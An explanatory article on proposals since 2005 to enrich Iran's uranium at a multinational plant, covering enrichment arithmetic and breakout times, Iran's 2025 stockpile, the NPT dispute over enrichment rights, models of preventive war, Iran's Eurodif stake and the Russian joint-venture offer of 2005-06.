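# Multinational uranium enrichment proposals for Iran as an alternative to military strikes

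## Uranium enrichment and the threat to bomb Iran's plants

A multinational enrichment plant prepares uranium for use in reactors and is owned jointly by several states or by companies from several states. Since 2005 Russia, Oman, the United States, independent experts and Iran have proposed enriching Iran's uranium at such a plant. Iran would get its reactor fuel, and Israel and the United States would no longer have a reason to bomb its nuclear sites. Nobody built the plant. Israel, joined by the United States, attacked those sites in June 2025, and both countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

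The dispute exists because a plant that makes reactor fuel can use the same machines and the same gas to make material for a bomb. The time this would take can be calculated, and it matters for every proposal.

### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Iran's engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so they connect many in a cascade, with each stage passing its richer gas to the next.

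Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent, according to *The Devil's Work*, an article on the physics of enrichment. Uranium is called low-enriched up to 20 percent and highly enriched above that, and weapons-grade begins at about 90 percent. Operators can reach higher levels in the same kind of plant by feeding the product back in or changing the piping between cascades.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and splits it into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of depleted leftovers, the tails. If f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the three streams, then

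SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

V is the value function, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either. Because no uranium is lost, F = P(p − w)/(f − w) and W = F − P.

A common allowance for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. To make that from natural uranium, with tails of 0.3 percent, a plant needs 5,456 kg of feed and discards 5,431 kg. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so the separative work is 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,820 SWU. The table repeats the calculation for uranium that is already partly enriched. Its last column gives the time each case would take in a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, a round figure used for illustration.

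| Starting material | Tails | Feed for 25 kg at 90% | Work | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 5,456 kg | 4,823 SWU | 352 days |
| 3.67% | 0.711% | 754 kg | 1,311 SWU | 96 days |
| 5% | 0.711% | 520 kg | 1,077 SWU | 79 days |
| 20% | 5% | 142 kg | 235 SWU | 17 days |
| 60% | 20% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 4 days |

These results depend on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. A plant that extracts more of it needs less feed but must do more separative work. The tails in the bottom row are still 20 percent enriched and can be used as feed again.

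Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent, the ceiling in the 2015 nuclear deal, takes nearly three quarters of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in a bomb. Most of the work comes early because the centrifuges start with more than five tonnes of almost pure uranium-238 and handle only 44 kg in the last stage.

Any enrichment plant large enough to fuel a power reactor could also make enough weapons-grade uranium for bombs. In a worked example from MIT, producing 20 tonnes of fuel enriched to 3 percent, roughly a year's supply for a large power reactor, takes about 68,500 separative work units (SWU) with tails of 0.3 percent. The same amount of work could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for 14 bombs.

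The last column gives breakout times, or how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. These times are somewhat short because they exclude the days operators lose rearranging cascades. They also exclude the time needed to turn the uranium gas into metal and build the device.

### The stockpile of June 2025

For years the argument over Iran was mostly about the number and quality of its centrifuges. The bottom row of the table shows why focusing on these stopped being enough.

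The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimated what Iran held on 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli attack began. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the total was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was in gas form, ready to go back into centrifuges:

- 2,391.1 kg enriched up to 2 percent
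- 6,024.4 kg up to 5 percent
- 184.1 kg up to 20 percent
- 440.9 kg up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg

The 60 percent material made up less than a twentieth of the stockpile by weight. One bomb takes 44 kg of it as feed, so there was enough for ten bombs, which agrees with the Associated Press (2025) estimate of as many as ten. Making all ten would take about 560 SWU, compared with nearly 11,000 SWU from the 5 percent stock and about 48,000 from natural uranium. The 60 percent stock had grown by 32.3 kg in roughly the last four weeks before the attack, about three quarters of the feed for another bomb.

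Before the attack Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges at three declared plants, but with its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium it would not need large plants to make a bomb. A covert plant of 500 SWU a year, a tenth the size of the one in the table, would take almost ten years to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb, but about six weeks if it started with 60 percent material. Inspectors could not rule out that Iran had spare centrifuges for such a plant, because in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal. The IAEA then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it does not expect to recover that information.

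The bombing also left the inspectors unable to determine where the uranium stockpile was. After 13 June, and at least until the agency's September report, they had no access to any safeguarded site in Iran except the Bushehr power station. On 12 June, Iran had told them of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. They planned to examine it the next day but never got there.

Multinational ownership settles who controls an enrichment plant, but it doesn't address the several hundred kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium already in Iran unless the deal also requires shipping that uranium abroad or diluting it.

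### Capability and the decision to build

This arithmetic does not show whether Iran meant to build a bomb. According to most public assessments, it had not decided to. Davenport (2026) reviews them in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. In 2007 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had ended an organised weapons programme in 2003. The IAEA reached much the same conclusion in 2015, adding that some relevant work had continued until 2009 and that it had no credible evidence of any after that. According to the 2025 US threat assessment, Iran was not building a weapon and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the old programme, though pressure on him to do so had probably grown. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 2 March 2026, during the second war, that his agency saw no sign of a structured weapons programme.

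Davenport writes for the Arms Control Association, which favours negotiated limits, and her article is a polemic against the American negotiators. But the intelligence she cites comes from the government that carried out the strikes. She also concedes that after the United States left the 2015 deal in 2018, Iran took steps that would let it make a weapon faster if it chose to.

Supporters and opponents of a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, can accept the same facts about Iran. Supporters care less about whether Iran has decided to build a weapon than about how long the world would have to react once it did. When the last stage of enrichment takes days, an accurate report that Iran has not decided may be out of date before anyone can act on it. Opponents reply that Iran went more than twenty years without making that decision, and that bombing is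 likely to provoke it. A shared plant would have to address the concern about reaction time, because no ownership arrangement can prove what a government intends.

### The right to enrich

Iran answers demands that it give up its enrichment capability by claiming a legal right to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member, including Iran, renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II", which forbid the spread of nuclear weapons.

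Iran reads that right broadly, as covering enrichment, and treats the matter as one of national sovereignty. This reading has respectable support. Its fullest statement is in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), in which an independent group of experts concluded from the treaty's wording and negotiating history that a member in good standing may carry out every stage of fuel production at home, so long as it keeps its promise not to seek weapons.

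American officials have long defended the narrow reading of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mentions nuclear energy but not enrichment. Many states use nuclear energy with fuel they buy, so a right to nuclear energy need not imply a right to enrich. This reading leads easily to the demand for zero enrichment, meaning that no one may enrich uranium on Iranian soil.

Even on the broad reading, the full right depends on a state's good standing, and Iran's opponents have used that condition to argue against it. In September 2005 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to report nuclear work, and in December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment. The treaty does not specify whether or when a state that has lost its good standing can regain the full right.

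A jointly owned plant appeals to negotiators because it might let them leave the legal dispute over Article IV unresolved. Iran could say that it was enriching uranium, the other parties could say that Iran was not doing so alone, and each could keep its own interpretation of the article.

### Where the idea of a multinational plant came from

The idea dates to 1946, when the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that states hand ownership and control of their civil nuclear activities to an international authority. Interest revived in the 1970s, after India tested a nuclear explosive and the oil crisis raised expectations of many new reactors, but it produced nothing tangible. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, took up the idea again in September 2003, a year after the disclosure of Iran's plant at Natanz. In June 2004 he appointed the expert group, led by Bruno Pellaud, a Swiss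 former head of IAEA safeguards, and it reported in February 2005.

The IAEA group suggested five approaches, which it expected states to introduce gradually:

1. long-term commercial fuel contracts with government backing
2. guarantees of supply with the IAEA as guarantor, for example through a fuel bank
3. voluntary conversion of existing national plants into multinational ones
4. new plants under joint ownership or management, particularly regional ones
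5. a wider system of shared fuel production by region or continent, should nuclear power expand

Two working examples of multinational enrichment encouraged the experts. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, kept commercial management separate from a committee of the three governments. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and delivered it to the foreign partners who had helped pay for the plant. The experts thought that the Urenco model, with strict control of technology and staff, could make it extremely difficult for one partner to break away. But neither case closely matches Iran's. Urenco's partners were allies, and France already had nuclear weapons, so nobody had reason to fear what it might do with the Eurodif plant.

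The group acknowledged the weaknesses of multinational plants. A host state could expel the foreign staff, leave the treaty on three months' notice and run the plant by itself. It could also apply its new knowledge in a covert plant elsewhere. Foreign partners might acquire technology they should not have. The economic case was not strong either, because the ordinary market already supplied most countries with enriched uranium reliably, though perhaps not those with political reasons to doubt their suppliers. The members did not all agree that such plants were desirable or even feasible.

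They also rejected, for the time being, a rule that enrichment may take place only in multinational plants. They argued that such a rule would change the bargain in Article IV, and that states without nuclear weapons would probably accept it only if it applied to every state and came with further disarmament. That left voluntary arrangements, which states join if the incentives suit them.

The group judged each option by how well it would prevent proliferation and assure fuel supplies, but did not consider whether it would protect a plant from air attack. The later proposals for Iran also had to offer that protection, because threats to bomb the country's plants had begun by 2005.

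### Threats and events, 2002 to 2026

Israel's threats were credible because its aircraft had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. American presidents were vaguer. George W. Bush said in August 2005 that all options were on the table, and Barack Obama said in March 2012 that he would not hesitate to use force when necessary. The most exact threat came from Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, at the United Nations that September. He based his limit on the amount of enriched uranium Iran had, rather than its number of centrifuges, and drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched (20 percent) uranium for one weapon.

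- **August 2002:** An exiled opposition group, the People's Mujahedin of Iran, discloses nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak.
- **August 2004:** Moshe Ya'alon, Israel's chief of staff, suggests that Israel not rely on others to deal with Iran's programme. Iran promises to retaliate for any strike.
- **September 2005:** The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In the same month President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad offers foreign companies a part in Iran's nuclear programme.
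- **June 2008:** Israel's deputy prime minister, Shaul Mofaz, calls an attack unavoidable if Iran carries on. More than 100 Israeli warplanes fly an exercise that American officials take for a rehearsal.
- **September 2012:** Netanyahu draws his red line.
- **July 2015:** Iran and six powers conclude the nuclear deal, which the United States leaves in May 2018.
- **June 2025:** Israel and then the United States bomb Iran's enrichment plants.
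- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel attack again. A ceasefire follows in April.
- **June 2026:** Washington and Tehran reach a memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). It soon unravels over the Strait of Hormuz.
- **Late 2026:** Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, rules out sending enriched uranium abroad, in The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026). On 1 December Qatar is still trying to revive the talks, as described in The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

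## How shared ownership could change a decision to attack

A state considering a preventive attack compares a cost that it is sure to pay with a benefit that it can only estimate, namely a smaller chance that its rival gets a bomb. In the simplest form, it attacks if

(r₀ − r₁) × L > C.

- r₀ is the chance that the rival gets a bomb within some period, say ten years, if nobody attacks.
- r₁ is the same chance after an attack.
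- L is the loss the attacker expects from a rival bomb. It covers a nuclear strike, but also the leverage a nuclear-armed rival would have in every later dispute.
- C is the cost of attacking: aircraft and crews, retaliation, diplomatic damage and harm to third parties.

An attack can also make a rival more determined. If r₁ is higher than r₀, as opponents of bombing Iran expect, the left side is negative and no loss is large enough to justify the attack.

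A multinational plant can lower r₀. A government can order the engineers at its own national plant to enrich further, but at a multinational plant it would first have to overcome resistance from foreign managers. Under black-box operation, where the host receives enriched uranium but has no access to the centrifuge technology, its engineers may be unable to run the machines alone. The multinational plant also removes the civilian need for a national one. If the host closes its own plants in return, r₀ falls further, and anyone who later finds a covert plant will know it was not meant to make reactor fuel.

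Shared ownership can also raise C, because bombs would kill the partners' engineers and destroy property the partners paid for. The size of the increase depends on the partners, since an attacker will worry more about killing staff from an ally or a great power than staff from a state it is willing to offend. The attacker can also lower C by warning the staff to leave.

Ownership does very little to L, which depends on what the threatening state thinks a bomb would do to it.

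### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented, and all losses are on the same arbitrary scale. Suppose the chance of a bomb is 0.3 with a national plant and 0.15 with a consortium, and a strike halves it in either case. The attacker's loss from carrying out the strike is 10 with a national plant and 14 with a consortium.

| Plant | Loss | Chance without a strike | Chance after a strike | Benefit of striking | Cost | Decision |
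|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 100 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 15 | 10 | Attack |
| Joint | 100 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 7.5 | 14 | No attack |
| National | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 150 | 10 | Attack |
| Joint | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 75 | 14 | Attack |

With the loss at 100, the consortium prevents the attack, mostly because it lowers the chance of a bomb. Raising the cost of attacking to 14 would not have been enough on its own, because with the chance still at 0.3, the benefit would be 15.

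If the state puts its loss at 1,000, the same consortium does not prevent the attack. To prevent an attack that has a cost of 14, it would have to bring the chance of a bomb below 0.028. The consortium changes the decision only for a state that puts its loss between about 67 and 187. A state with a lower figure would not have attacked the national plant, and a state with a higher one would attack the joint plant too.

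Two governments can agree on every fact about a plant and still disagree about whether to bomb it. A host with nuclear weapons may seem far more dangerous to a small country within range of its missiles than to a distant power with a large nuclear arsenal. An arrangement that satisfies the United States may not satisfy Israel, and the host gains little from it if either attacks anyway.

The example multiplies chance by loss, so a 3 percent chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a 30 percent chance of losing 100. This equal weighting may understate the difficulty. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* models preventive war when states can borrow money, and in that model the most dangerous shifts in power are the less probable but more extreme ones.

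### What warning is worth

The inequality assumes that a threatening state must attack now or never. In practice, it can wait and attack only if the host starts to break out, provided it finds out in time. Foreign engineers who work in the plant every day would notice new piping between cascades, and expelling them would also warn the threatening state.

Take the national plant again, with the loss at 100. Attacking now costs 10 and leaves an expected loss of 15, a total of 25. Suppose instead that the state waits, that it has a chance s of learning of a breakout in time, and that a late strike works half the time. Its expected loss is then

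0.3 × [s × (10 + 50) + (1 − s) × 100] = 30 − 12s.

Waiting is better than attacking once the probability of timely warning, s, exceeds about 0.42. For a state with a loss of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.95, so it would need to be almost sure of timely warning before it let the plant run.

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act, and how much time it leaves depends more on the uranium in Iran than on who owns the plant. If a consortium agreement left the stock of 60 percent enriched uranium in place, the partners in a plant of 5,000 SWU a year would have only about four days to respond after Iran expelled them.

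### The commitment problem

So far the example has taken the consortium's effect on r₀ as given. But the host has to keep its partners for decades, and it may need them less each year as its engineers gain experience. It can promise not to expel them, but no court or police force could enforce that promise.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly for both sides, there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Rational leaders may still fail to reach one, sometimes because they cannot trust each other to keep to it. Fearon explains preventive war this way. In his model, a rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and its rival will then have to give way. Even if the rising state concedes everything now, that may not make up for years of worse terms later. The rival attacks because it fears the peace it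 would have to accept in the future, even if it does not expect the rising state to attack.

In the model, each side understands the other's motives correctly. This matters for Iran, where much of the argument has been about intentions. A host government could be sincere in its commitments to its partners, and a threatening state could believe it but still doubt that the arrangement would survive a change in the balance of power.

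Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turns this into a simple test. Let Δ be the rise in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the disputed prize that a war would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The shift must be large and fast compared with what the two sides save by staying at peace.

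Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory, and an enrichment plant fits this description well. He builds on Fearon's earlier result that if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and nobody fights. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as when a mountain pass changes hands. With an enrichment plant, the sharp shift would come if the host seized the plant and went from no control over the centrifuges to full control. Limits on capacity and stocks would make this shift smaller, but it could never be very small for a plant large enough to fuel a power reactor.

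Fearon points out that a rising state may want to "transfer away or otherwise limit the sources of its new strength" to avoid an attack. He compares this to the old European practice in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. Such a transfer is the closest thing in his theory to a jointly owned plant, but it works only if it is reliable. A plant outside Iran would meet that condition fairly well, but a plant inside Iran would meet it only to the extent that Iran could not run it without its partners. How long a seizure would take depends on the plant's design.

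The threatening state also has a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, it would not need to attack now if it could commit itself to fighting later. A consortium treaty might help by naming expulsion of the partners as grounds for using force. But the threatening state would then have to keep forces ready for as long as the plant ran, and Powell shows that a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. That preference is weaker if the host's engineers and their knowledge would survive the bombing, because the state would still have to monitor the host after the war.

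The host also has reason to distrust its partners. If it gives up its national plants, they could later withhold fuel, and it would have less to bargain with. Finland faced a similar problem in an example Fearon gives. In 1939 it refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war.

### What models of proliferation add

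Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, apply this reasoning to states that choose whether to arm. If the decision to arm is fully visible to other states, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. But a state that can hide the decision may be tempted to present the bomb as an accomplished fact, and its adversaries, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence. Benson and Wen (2012) compare ambiguity with inspections and likewise find that inspections make peace and non-proliferation more likely in most circumstances.

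These results favour a consortium to the extent that it makes the host's choices visible. But resident foreign staff can vouch only for the plant they work in. A state that fears a covert plant elsewhere still faces the kind of hidden decisions Debs and Monteiro describe, and might strike a well-run joint plant along with every other site it suspects.

Better monitoring of a nuclear programme, or measures to delay it, may also encourage proliferation, according to Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). They model a state that watches a rival's programme imperfectly and, without a deal, waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. A plausible reason for the finding is that a state that feels well informed is more willing to wait, which makes the early stages of a programme safer for its rival. Bas and Coe also report that a programme's progress,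 and intelligence estimates of it, explain most dealings between states seeking a bomb and their potential attackers. If so, a consortium would do more to prevent an attack by visibly holding the programme back than by placing foreign engineers at sites that might be bombed.

In separate work on nuclear deals, Bas and Coe conclude that a state will agree to stop only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to offer the state more and is enforced by the threat of immediate conflict, while an early deal relies on sanctions. A state that expects the better terms will reject the early offer and continue its programme. A potential host would therefore have a reason to refuse a share in an enrichment plant abroad while its programme is young, if it expects to get a joint plant at home later. It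 also means that the consortium would depend on the threat of bombing even after the partners signed.

*Hedging for Better Bets* offers a more hopeful model, in which a declining state is unsure whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. If the declining state hedges with limited containment, the rising state's cooperation becomes a credible sign of good intentions, which can prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Accepting foreign managers could be such a sign, provided that a government set on a bomb would refuse them. But that government might well accept them if its engineers would learn how to enrich uranium at the plant.

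### How joint ownership could backfire

Training is the most obvious danger, because the host's engineers could use their new skills in a covert plant. In the online appendix to their article, Debs and Monteiro assume that arming makes sense only if its effect is worth more than the investment. A consortium that trains the host's staff and pays for its equipment reduces the investment the host would have to make. Black-box operation, which denies the host access to the centrifuge technology, limits this danger but gives the host less of what it wants from the deal.

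Nuclear know-how can also shift the balance of power before anyone builds a bomb. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how the ability to make nuclear weapons can give a state influence in some conditions and cause instability in others. A state threatening to attack might therefore see the consortium itself as the shift in power it wanted to prevent.

Partners also make the plant respectable, so a government that had spent years condemning enrichment in the host state would find it harder to object to a plant its allies partly owned, and harder to win support for sanctions if the host later broke the rules. Legitimate orders for centrifuge parts could hide illicit ones. The Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), summarising Bas and Coe, warns that a policy meant to discourage one state from seeking a bomb may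 encourage another to seek one. If a state can win a jointly owned plant by first building a national one under threat of attack, others may try the same.

Shared ownership makes an attack more harmful to the attacker, which protects the plant whether or not the host is cheating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a consortium leaves the chance of a bomb at 0.3 but has so many foreign staff on site that the attacker would lose 16 by striking. If a bomb would mean a loss of 100, the benefit of striking is 15, so the threatening state does not attack. Its expected loss is then 30. Bombing the national plant earlier would have left it with an expected loss of 25, so it would have good reason to strike before the consortium opened.

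A strike becomes easier to justify once a real breakout begins. If the chance of a bomb rises to 0.9 and a strike would halve it, the benefit is 45, well above the harm of 16. But the partner governments would probably want to get their people out before a strike, and the host could refuse to let them go. If the host had kept any uranium enriched to 60 percent, it might need to hold them for only four days.

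## Enrichment abroad: Iran's Eurodif stake and the Russian joint-venture offer

If the enrichment plant is outside Iran, the Iranian government cannot seize the centrifuges or detain the people who run them. As a shareholder and customer, Iran helps pay for the plant and receives some of the product, while another state keeps the centrifuges.

Iran would supply natural uranium, either as ore concentrate (yellowcake) or converted into uranium hexafluoride. The foreign plant would enrich it, and a fuel factory would make the enriched uranium into rods for an Iranian reactor. Some years later the supplier would take back the spent rods because they contain plutonium, which can also be used in bombs.

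The shares would give Iran votes in the company, part of the profits and, if the contract provided for it, a claim to part of the enriched uranium. They would not let Iran run the plant, and the host state could still stop a shipment at the border. In France, Iran kept its stake in Eurodif but lost its claim to the enriched uranium.

### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Eurodif built its plant at Tricastin in southern France. Iran owned its part through Sofidif, a company it shared with the French Atomic Energy Commission. According to a 1977 American survey quoted in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif held 25 percent of Eurodif and Iran held 40 percent of Sofidif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 percent in Eurodif. Iran also took 20 percent of Coredif, which the same partners founded in 1975 to build a second plant if demand justified one.

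The terms of Iran's stake in Eurodif appear in the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Under agreements of 23 February 1975, Iran lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran's atomic energy organisation would control 10 percent of Eurodif's capital and have a right to the same share of its enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

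The revolution ended the arrangement before it had produced anything; Eurodif's plant began operating only in 1979. Iran's agencies stopped paying Eurodif and stopped telling it how much enrichment they needed. In June 1979 the new government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would no longer buy enriched uranium.

Eurodif and Sofidif went to arbitration for compensation. To make sure they could collect, they also asked a Paris court to freeze the money that France owed Iran under the loan, and the court froze a provisional nine billion francs. The two sides fought over that order for most of a decade:

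- **April 1982:** The Paris appeal court lifts the freeze. Once repaid, it reasons, the money would be Iranian public funds, which state immunity protects.
- **March 1984:** The Court of Cassation overturns that ruling, because a state can lose immunity over money it has put into the commercial activity that gave rise to the claim.
- **July 1986:** The Versailles appeal court finds that the loan meets this test and keeps the freeze in place.
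- **March 1989:** The Court of Cassation dismisses Iran's appeals.

Iran had made the loan as part of a deal to obtain fuel, and its partners were now using the debt as security for their claims against Iran.

France and Iran nearly settled in July 1991. Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, asked for enriched uranium at the last moment and France refused, according to French press reports summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. The two sides reached a settlement at the end of 1991 that included no uranium. Iran got back $1.6 billion, covering the loan and interest, and the French companies received compensation, partly through an export insurer.

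Iran remained a shareholder in Sofidif, but on weaker terms. Tayara's *Is Iran's share in a French enrichment company behind Fabius's hard line?* reprints an April 2007 statement in which a French foreign ministry spokesman described them. Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. It could not collect its dividends either, because UN sanctions adopted in December 2006 covered its atomic energy organisation. Eurodif never delivered any enriched uranium to Iran.

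### What Tehran and its critics make of the case

Iranian officials cite the French refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must make its own fuel. Iran owned a tenth of the plant, had paid more than a billion dollars and received no uranium. Tayara's article likewise describes France refusing Iran its share after the revolution, but leaves out that the new Iranian government had itself cancelled the purchases.

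Critics point first to Iran's cancellation in 1979. Iran asked for uranium again in 1991, when it had no working nuclear power station to use it in. Iran got its loan back with interest. Eurodif meanwhile supplied other customers dependably, and by the mid-2000s it was exporting fuel to almost 100 reactors.

The critics explain the break better, but Iran's complaint about its position afterwards has some merit. The French state owed the money, French courts decided whether to freeze it, and the French government could refuse to let uranium leave the country. As Arms Control Today points out, Eurodif operated under French law alone, whereas Urenco rests on an agreement among three governments. Eurodif's foreign partners also lacked the technical information to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new machines. No independent body could make the plant deliver to a partner on bad terms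 with France.

### The Russian offer

Russia had raised joint enrichment with Iran by May 2005 without result, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Tehran Announces New Nuclear Deal with Moscow*. The proposal became public on 2 November, when diplomats said Russia was prepared to host a joint venture, according to Dawn's *Russia offers joint N-venture to Iran* (2005). Igor Ivanov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, took the proposal to Tehran that month.

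Under the Russian offer, Iran would convert its uranium at home and own part of a centrifuge plant in Russia that would enrich it. Iran's share would be 49 percent, according to *Security Council Mulls Response to Iran* in Arms Control Today. A US State Department official told the same publication, for *Russia Joins Diplomatic Push on Iran*, that Iran would have no access to the centrifuges. The table compares this offer with the contract Russia had already signed to fuel the Bushehr reactor in Iran.

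| | Joint-venture offer, 2005–06 | Bushehr contract, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Iran | Russia |
| Conversion to gas | Iran, perhaps with the last step in Russia | Russia |
| Enrichment | Joint company in Russia, run by Russians | Russia |
| Finished fuel | Undecided | Russia |
| Spent fuel | Returns to Russia | Returns to Russia after cooling in Iran |
| Iran's share of the enrichment plant | 49 percent | None |

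The United States and the European Union backed the offer, although it meant accepting conversion in Iran, which they had previously opposed. A Western diplomat said the old position "had not been getting us anywhere". The Europeans wanted Iran to convert only its own uranium and export the product. George W. Bush endorsed the Russian plan in late January 2006, provided that all the fuel came from Russian soil and UN inspectors could monitor its transport to Iran.

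Western governments also had a tactical reason to support the Russian offer. They wanted Russia and China to vote to send Iran's case to the UN Security Council, and Russia would be more likely to agree once its own diplomacy had failed. Kerr, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, calls this one of the major reasons for their support. They stood to gain something if the offer failed, though that doesn't mean they wanted it to.

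The plan would have reduced the chance of an Iranian bomb more than a joint plant inside Iran would have, as long as Iran closed its own enrichment programme. Gary Milhollin and Valerie Lincy, of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, objected that Iran would keep much dangerous equipment. They preferred the example of Libya, which in 2003 let foreign governments remove everything useful for enrichment.

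Iran worried about being attacked even if it accepted the Russian offer. It was reportedly asking Russia for assurances against sanctions or a strike by Israel or the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Russia's Nuclear Deal with Iran* (2006). The Bush administration had said in December that it would consider offering its own security assurances only if Iran cooperated with the IAEA.

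### Rejection, agreement in principle and collapse

Iran first clearly refused the Russian offer on 12 November 2005. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said after meeting Ivanov that Iran's fuel "will be produced inside Iran", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tehran Rejects Plan for Iran to Enrich Uranium in Russia*. Three days earlier, he had instead offered foreigners a 35 percent share in enrichment at Natanz.

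Russia repeated its offer on 24 December. The next day Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Hamid Reza Asefi, said Iran had received no specific proposal and would in any case insist on enriching at home, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Rejects Moscow Offer To Enrich Uranium In Russia* (2005). Within days the Iranian negotiator Javad Vaidi promised to study the idea seriously. He also said it might help improve Iran's own centrifuge programme, an outcome Russia meant to prevent. A Russian embassy official had already ruled out any Iranian access to the technology, even if Iranians visited the plant, according to Arms Control Today's *New Iran Talks Set, but Prospects Gloomy*.

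In January Iran broke the seals on its enrichment equipment and announced that it was resuming research. On 25 January its chief nuclear negotiator, Ali Larijani, welcomed the Russian proposal but said it needed improvement. On 4 February the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. The major powers had agreed that the Council would not act until after the board's March meeting, which left about a month for a deal. Iran began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge on 11 February.

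Negotiators met in Moscow on 20 and 21 February. Rajab Safarov, who ran a Moscow research centre on Iran, listed Iran's three conditions in RFE/RL's *Russia/Iran* (2006):

1. Iran would enrich some of its uranium at home.
2. Iranian specialists would take part in the enrichment in Russia.
3. Other countries would join the venture, so that Russia could not stop deliveries on its own.

Iran's first condition would have preserved the programme that the offer was meant to replace, and its second would have trained people to run that programme. Only the third, that China join as a partner, was compatible with the purpose of the deal, and Russia did not officially object to it.

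On 26 February, at Bushehr, Aghazadeh announced an agreement in principle to set up a joint company. His Russian counterpart, Sergei Kiriyenko, said that almost no organisational, technical or financial problems remained. But the two sides had not agreed on what Iran would give up in return. Aghazadeh mentioned an Iranian precondition, which a European diplomat took to be enrichment at home. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Iran had to suspend enrichment until the IAEA had answered its outstanding questions. A member of the Russian delegation said that Iran's insistence on doing its research at home "defeats the very purpose of the joint venture", according to DW's *Russia Ties Iran Moratorium to Joint Enrichment Deal* (2006).

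In early March diplomats described a possible compromise. Iran would postpone industrial enrichment for two years but keep a research programme, which Iran took to mean up to 3,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *US rejects Russian proposal on Iran* (2006). The White House rejected enrichment on any scale that would let Iran develop the technology for weapons. On 7 March Lavrov denied proposing any such compromise.

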